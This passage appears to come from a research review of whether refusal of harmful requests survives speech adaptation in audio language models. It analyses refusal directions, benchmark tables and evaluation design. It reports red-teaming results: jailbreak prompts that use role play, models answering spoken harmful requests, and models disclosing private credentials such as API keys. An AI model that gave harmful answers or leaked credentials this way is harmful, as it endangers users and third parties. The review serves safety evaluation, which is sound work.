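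A projection onto the old direction can therefore fall because the refusal signal shrank or because it kept its strength and changed direction. Suppose the signal in Audio Flamingo 3 kept its strength of 186 but moved to a new direction whose cosine similarity with the old one was 0.2 (a value of 1 would mean no change in direction). Its projection onto the old direction would be about 37, close to the 34 that Roh and colleagues measured. Since the model refused less often, the signal likely weakened somewhat, but the projection alone can't show how much.

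The damage could also include movement of the direction itself. When Du and colleagues added a training penalty for changes in the projection, the direction moved less and the models stayed safer. Strong penalties also made the models learn less, so the penalty may have protected safety partly by limiting how much the models changed overall.

Recalculating the refusal direction after training can produce an unreliable result. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to update the direction during fine-tuning. The new directions were unstable and often failed tests of whether adding them caused refusal and removing them prevented it, so the paper's method uses a fixed direction. A before-and-after study should therefore report both the old direction and a recalculated one, and test each by intervention.

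#### Directions calculated from speech

Those tests are especially important for directions taken from spoken prompts. In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to make Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio refuse more often by adding such directions, but harmful answers became more common. The researchers concluded that speech activations are unsuitable for this purpose and derived their directions from typed refusal instructions instead.

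A reversed subtraction may be a simpler explanation for part of this failure. One of their directions was the average for safe prompts minus the average for harmful ones, whereas Arditi and colleagues subtracted the safe average from the harmful one. If the multiplier was positive, adding this direction should make refusal less likely. Their other direction, the average for refused harmful prompts minus the average for answered ones, was not reversed, but it also failed.

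Roh and colleagues' direction is of the same kind as the one that failed in two models, including Kimi-Audio. They analysed different models and may have found directions that work, but they report only projections. By contrast, Foo and Lee's speech direction raised the refusal score when they added it in Qwen2.5-Omni.

Refusal may also involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 types of refusal in text models and finds a distinct direction for each. It also finds that some parts of refusal remain after a direction is removed. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes related work in which families of directions can control refusal. An unchanged projection along one direction therefore doesn't show that a trained model is undamaged.

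### Combining the internal and behavioural tests

The four-cell layout works for activations too. An evaluator with access to the weights of both versions could proceed as follows:

1. Compare the vectors that enter the backbone for the same clips, to confirm that the encoder and projector did not change.
2. In each version, calculate one direction from typed prompts and another from spoken ones, using harmful prompts and benign twins with the same style of phrasing.
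3. On new prompts, check that each direction causes refusal when added and prevents it when removed.
4. Measure the gap between the average projections of harmful and benign prompts in all four cells, along both the old and the recalculated directions.
5. In the trained version, restore the original projection on spoken harmful prompts, generate full replies, and see whether refusals return.

Step 4 includes the benign twins because training can shift every activation by the same amount. Roh and colleagues projected only harmful prompts, so such a shift would look like a loss of refusal even if the gap between harmful and benign prompts stayed the same.

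Step 5 adapts Foo and Lee's restoration test to damage from training. If restoring the projection brings refusals back without making the model refuse the benign twins, the lost signal probably caused much of the damage. If nothing changes, the problem may be in another direction or a later layer.

To detect damage specific to speech, the evaluator would check that the gap shrinks on spoken prompts but holds on typed ones, and that the difference of differences in harmful-response rates is positive. If the gap shrinks on both forms but only spoken refusals fail, typed prompts may have started further from the point where the model complies. In that case, the damage to the weights is general, and more training could make typed refusals fail too.

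## What published comparisons show when judged by this design

Six questions cover most of what a reader needs to ask about a published comparison of typed and spoken prompts:

1. Did the evaluators test the true backbone on typed prompts?
2. Did they test the adapted model on the same typed prompts?
3. Did they play the same requests to the adapted model as speech?
4. If the clips came with a carrier instruction, did the typed prompts include it too?
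5. Did they use several voices?
6. Did they check whether the model heard the requests correctly?

A comparison can measure the adaptation effect only if the answers to the first two questions are yes, and the speech-input effect only if the answers to the second and third are yes. The answers to the last three affect how meaningful a measured speech-input effect is.

These are the answers for five studies:

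| Study | True backbone | Adapted model, typed | Same prompts, spoken | Instruction matched | Several voices | Hearing checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 2024 | For SALMONN only | Yes | Yes | Closely | One TTS system | Not in the main tests |
| Yang and colleagues, 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Probably | One TTS system | Not in the main tests |
| *JALMBench* | No | Yes, half the models with a silent clip | Yes | None described | Yes | Spoken quiz only |
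| *VoxSafeBench* | No | Yes, except GPT-4o-Audio | Yes | None described | Yes | Clips only |
| Djanibekov and colleagues | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Three | Clips only |

### How much these studies reveal about adaptation

The speech-input effect is available for most of these models, but the adaptation effect is almost entirely missing. Yang and colleagues (2024) measured it for the two SALMONN models, whose backbone, Vicuna, had no safety training to lose. For the Qwen models, they used a close relative of the backbone. *VoxSafeBench* includes three text models (DeepSeek-V3, Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5.2), but only to check that its expected answers were reasonable, and none is the backbone of an open speech model in the test.

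Djanibekov and colleagues list two text models beside two speech models, Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni, and conclude that the underlying text models are safe. But the text rows could report results for either the backbones or the speech models given typed input. In both cases, one of the three rates is missing.

Even when a study doesn't test the backbone, the adapted model's harmful-response rate on typed prompts sets an upper limit on the adaptation effect, because the backbone's rate can't be below zero. In *JALMBench*, Qwen2-Audio answered 6.9 percent of typed requests harmfully, so adaptation can't have added more than 6.9 percentage points on those requests, whatever the backbone was. Spirit LM answered 56.1 percent harmfully, which makes its limit too high to be useful.

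The limit applies only to losses, since adaptation may also have made a model safer, and only to the prompts tested. In *VoxSafeBench*, Qwen3-Omni refused 98.0 percent of plain harmful requests typed in English, so adaptation can have lowered its refusal rate on those requests by at most 2 points. It refused only 43.6 percent of typed requests disguised to get round refusal, and its backbone might have refused many more.

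*JALMBench* also allows a rough comparison with a backbone, though it wasn't designed for one. It lists Qwen2-7B-Instruct as the text model behind both Freeze-Omni and VITA-1.5. Freeze-Omni's developers kept that model frozen, so Freeze-Omni's typed rate of 9.8 percent should be close to the backbone's. VITA-1.5's typed rate was 12.6 percent, which suggests an adaptation effect of about 2.8 points.

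That is a difference of seven requests out of 246, about one standard error if we treat the two runs as independent. The comparison is also rough because the evaluators had to put Freeze-Omni's typed requests in the system prompt, and because VITA-1.5's training covered images as well as speech. Running Qwen2-7B-Instruct itself on the 246 typed requests would replace this estimate with a proper measurement.

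### Plain harmful requests

*VoxSafeBench* offers the broadest evidence that refusal of openly harmful requests can carry over to speech. Its clean clips use neutral voices. Its varied clips differ in accent, age and emotion, and 30 percent of them have background noise or music. These are the shares of English requests that six of the models refused:

| Model | Typed (%) | Clean speech (%) | Varied speech (%) |
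|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4 | 98.5 | 98.2 |
| Mimo-Audio | 93.3 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0 | 98.2 | 98.1 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | – | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89.3 | 92.2 | 91.5 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 82.5 | 92.1 | 92.3 |

In both English and Chinese, every open model and GPT-4o-Audio refused more than 91 percent of the requests in every form tested. Gemini-3-Flash's refusals in Chinese fell from 89.1 percent on typed requests to 84.7 percent on varied speech, the largest loss in this part of the benchmark. This contradicts the paper's statement that the Gemini models refused even more often in speech.

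The refusal rate for typed requests was high enough that speech could easily have lowered it, so the lack of a drop is informative. Some evaluation choices may still have made the effect look smaller than it is. The judge counted a harmless deflection as a refusal, so a model that misheard a request and changed the subject could get credit for refusing it. The developers also used greedy decoding, which can hide a fall in the probability of refusal.

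The third choice was to discard any clip whose transcript had a word error rate above 5 percent. This filter removed 6.8 percent of clips in Indian English and 9.2 percent in African English, compared with 1.4 to 5.3 percent across the Chinese varieties. It keeps faulty clips out of the test but also removes some of the speech a model is most likely to mishear. Speakers of Indian and African English may therefore get worse results than the benchmark suggests.

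*VoxSafeBench* also asked the models directly whether each request was unsafe, which resembles the harm-recognition check described earlier. Kimi-Audio called 77.4 percent of typed English requests unsafe but only 58.5 percent of the clean spoken ones. Its refusal rate fell by less than one point, even though it seemed much worse at recognising harm in speech.

Mimo-Audio called only 12.3 percent of the typed requests unsafe, compared with 81.0 percent of the spoken ones, but refused more than 93 percent in both forms. Perhaps it tends to answer "no" to typed questions of this kind, but either way, its answers are a poor guide to whether it will refuse. An evaluator would want to confirm that a model's answers match its refusals of typed requests before using them to explain its response to speech.

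#### Two results for LLaMA-Omni

Djanibekov and colleagues appear to find no effect of speech input. Before they added their attack, every text and speech model in their table had a harmful-response rate of 0.0 percent on 246 questions, which would normally mean that each model's true rate was below about 1.2 percent.

*JALMBench* reports a very different result for one of the same speech models, LLaMA-Omni, which answered 58.9 percent of the benchmark's plain spoken requests harmfully. The two tests used different questions, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a gap of almost 59 points. The *JALMBench* result fits Foo and Lee's finding that LLaMA-Omni refused almost nothing.

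Scoring is a more likely cause. Djanibekov and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model gave an affirmative reply, and their target replies contained only an affirmation, so a harmful answer that went straight to the instructions might not have counted. *JALMBench* had GPT-4o rate the whole reply from 1 to 5 and counted a 4 or 5 as harmful. Two human annotators labelled 180 of the replies, with a third settling disagreements, and their labels agreed with GPT-4o's at a Cohen's kappa of 0.97.

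The zeros also persisted under random noise, which Djanibekov and colleagues interpret as a sign that the models are resilient. But in their test of ordinary speech recognition, white noise of the same nominal strength raised Qwen2-Audio's word error rate on clear recordings from 2.64 to 27.88 percent. The zeros could therefore reflect speech recognition errors instead of resilience.

### Larger gaps on other tasks

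A model can refuse harmful requests equally well in speech and still lose other safeguards. *VoxSafeBench* asked models to repeat, format, check or save private credentials, such as account numbers and API keys. Averaged over English and Chinese, Gemini-3-Pro disclosed the credential in 23.9 percent of typed requests and 77.7 percent of clean spoken ones, a speech-input effect of 53.8 points. The same model refused harmful requests more often when they were spoken.

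Gemini-3-Pro's failure seems to come after it recognizes the credentials. When asked to identify sensitive content in English, it was correct for 73.9 percent of typed items and 76.9 percent of clean spoken ones. However, the detection questions and the requests for disclosure were separate tests.

By contrast, the open models Kimi-Audio, Mimo-Audio and Qwen3-Omni disclosed credentials 3 to 7 percentage points less often in speech than in text. They already disclosed 67 to 81 percent of them in text, so they had much less protection to lose.

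Jailbreak prompts, which use devices such as role play to avoid refusal, also gave mixed results. Kimi-Audio refused 78.0 percent of the single-turn English jailbreaks when they were typed and 63.3 percent when they were spoken. Gemini-3-Flash refused more when they were spoken, 47.7 percent compared with 17.4 percent when typed.

Gemini-3-Flash also identified 78.4 percent of the typed jailbreaks as unsafe when asked. If it judged and answered the same set of prompts, it must have identified at least 61 percent of them as unsafe but not refused them. Because this gap appeared with typed prompts, an evaluator who tested only spoken prompts and found the same gap could easily mistake a general weakness for a problem with speech.

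#### When the voice carries the risk

In another group of tests, the words are harmless and the risk comes from the speaker or the surroundings. In one test, a child asks how to use a power drill. A plain transcript would remove the reason for caution, so the developers compared the audio with a version that states the cue in words, such as "The speaker is a child".

Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Omni usually recognised a child's voice but failed to take it into account in their replies. When asked whether the speaker was a child or an adult, Gemini-3-Pro answered correctly for 83.1 percent of the clips. It took the child into account in 39.5 percent of its replies to the audio, compared with 85.0 percent when the cue was written. Qwen3-Omni recognised the child's voice in 90.0 percent of clips but took it into account in only 0.5 percent.

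This hearing check is the most complete in any of the five studies, because the tested model has to answer questions about the same audio. *VoxSafeBench* does not include an equivalent test for the words of its harmful requests. Asking the model to repeat each request would have shown whether it deflected because it misheard.

### Do discrete audio tokens preserve more safety?

*JALMBench* suggests that representing audio as discrete tokens may preserve the text model's safety better than representing it as continuous vectors, especially when developers train the model on sequences that mix audio and text. Each discrete token is one of a fixed set of symbols and stands for a short stretch of audio. The language model handles these tokens much like words.

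These are the harmful-response rates for its ten open models, with the speech-input effect calculated from them:

| Model | Sound | Text model listed | Typed (%) | Spoken (%) | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Voice | Discrete | GLM-4-9B-Base | 18.7 | 19.5 | 0.8 |
| SpeechGPT | Discrete | LLaMA-13B | 29.8 | 20.7 | −9.1 |
| Spirit LM | Discrete | Llama-2-7B | 56.1 | 27.2 | −28.9 |
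| Qwen2-Audio | Continuous | Qwen-7B | 6.9 | 7.3 | 0.4 |
| SALMONN | Continuous | Vicuna-13B | 38.2 | 38.6 | 0.4 |
| VITA-1.5 | Continuous | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 12.6 | 14.6 | 2.0 |
| DiVA | Continuous | LLaMA-3-8B | 5.3 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| Freeze-Omni | Continuous | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 9.8 | 13.0 | 3.2 |
| VITA-1.0 | Continuous | Mixtral-8x7B-v0.1 | 12.6 | 41.5 | 28.9 |
| LLaMA-Omni | Continuous | LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 9.6 | 58.9 | 49.3 |

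The average effect is −12.4 points for the discrete models and +12.4 for the continuous ones. This seems to support the proposal, but two continuous models, VITA-1.0 and LLaMA-Omni, account for most of the difference. The other five continuous models have effects of 3.2 points or less.

Two of the three discrete models also handle speech poorly. On a spoken science quiz with four options per question, SpeechGPT answered 3.3 percent correctly and Spirit LM 9.7 percent, both far below the 25 percent expected from guessing. They often failed to choose an option. Their lower spoken rates are therefore not evidence that discrete tokens preserve safety.

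The remaining model, GLM-4-Voice, gave harmful answers to typed and spoken requests at almost equal rates in the main results, but not in the voice tests or under attack. When the evaluators put examples of harmful answers before each request, it gave harmful answers to 14.3 percent of the typed prompts and 42.3 percent of the spoken ones. When they hid the request inside layers of storytelling, the rates were 43.1 percent for typed prompts and 26.0 percent for spoken ones.

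Speech adaptation can preserve safety only if the backbone had some. The text models listed for the three discrete systems appear from their names to be base models, which usually refuse very little. Elsewhere, the paper describes SpeechGPT's backbone as Vicuna-7B, another model without safety training. GLM-4-Voice probably learned most of its refusals during or after speech adaptation. Its similar rates for text and speech may come from training on both together, which could have the same effect without discrete tokens.

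The paper also presents, as evidence, plots of last-layer activations in three models. In GLM-4-Voice, typed and spoken requests overlap. In LLaMA-Omni, both harmful and benign spoken requests fall into one cluster. But Qwen2-Audio, which uses continuous vectors, separates harmful from benign speech and shows an even smaller effect than GLM-4-Voice. The paper accepts that better training can close the gap for continuous models, so its results do not establish how much the tokens matter.

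A fairer test would start with one chat model that refuses reliably and adapt two copies using the same recordings, one representing speech as discrete tokens and the other as continuous vectors. Testing the original and both copies on typed prompts, and then the copies on speech, would show whether the choice between tokens and vectors changes the adaptation effect, the speech-input effect or both.

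### Smaller speech-input effects in newer models

The clearest sign of improvement comes from three generations of Qwen speech models, released from 2023 to 2025. Yang and colleagues list their original harmful-response rates before testing a safety repair. Each rate is a share of attempts, and the last column gives the share of benign questions refused:

| Model | Typed (%) | Speech with typed instruction (%) | Speech alone (%) | Benign questions refused (%) |
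|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 19.49 | 56.65 | – | 1.14 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 10.93 | 28.11 | 6.17 | 1.31 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 13.09 | 10.00 | 8.63 | 1.66 |

With the typed instruction, the speech-input effect fell from 37.16 points in Qwen-Audio to 17.18 in Qwen2-Audio and −3.09 in Qwen2.5-Omni. The last figure may not differ from zero. Its standard error is about 1.1 points if every attempt is independent and up to 2.4 if repeated attempts at a question always give the same result. These estimates leave out any reduction in error from comparing the same questions in pairs.

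From Qwen2-Audio to Qwen2.5-Omni, the harmful-response rate on speech with an instruction fell by about 18 points, while the rate on typed input rose by about 2. The improvement is therefore specific to speech. The newer model still answered more than 98 percent of the benign questions, so the improvement doesn't come from refusing everything.

Speech alone shows no such improvement, and its rate was slightly higher in Qwen2.5-Omni than in Qwen2-Audio. The Qwen2-Audio figure is uncertain, because the group's 2024 results imply a rate of about 10 percent for speech alone, not 6.17 percent. With the higher figure, Qwen2.5-Omni would look slightly safer. Either way, the response to a harmful clip accompanied by a typed instruction changed most between the two generations.

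The repair in the same paper shows how closely refusals of typed and spoken questions can change together. Yang and colleagues compared a model's final activations for harmful questions that it had been told to refuse with those for their benign counterparts. They kept the part of the difference that made the model more likely to begin its answer with "I", as in "I'm sorry". They then trained the model to shift its activations by that amount for harmful questions and in the opposite direction for benign ones.

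The repair used only spoken training questions, with a typed instruction, but it also improved refusal of typed questions. In Qwen-Audio, the rate of harmful answers fell from 56.65 to 7.54 percent for spoken questions with an instruction and from 19.49 to 0.46 percent for typed questions. Refusals of benign questions rose only from 1.14 to 2.51 percent. In Qwen2-Audio, the speech-input effect shrank from 17.18 to 3.14 points. These results fit Foo and Lee's finding that typed and spoken refusals share much of their mechanism, although that finding came from a different model, Qwen2.5-Omni.

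The VITA models show a similar change between versions. In *JALMBench*, the speech-input effect fell from 28.9 points for VITA-1.0 to 2.0 for VITA-1.5, while the typed rate was 12.6 percent for both. But the developers also replaced the backbone, a Mixtral base model, with a Qwen2 model already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. The smaller effect could come from the new backbone, better speech training or both.

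The small effects in *VoxSafeBench* fit the same trend but can't establish it, because the benchmark includes no open model from 2023 or 2024. Some older models, including Qwen2-Audio in *JALMBench*, also show small effects on plain requests. To measure progress, an evaluator would need to give old and new models the same prompts, voices and instructions.

The newer results also do not show that speech adaptation itself has become less damaging. Qwen2.5-Omni's typed rate of 13.09 percent could include up to 13 points of damage from training, or none. Measuring that damage would take one more run, with the model's true backbone answering the same 350 typed questions.
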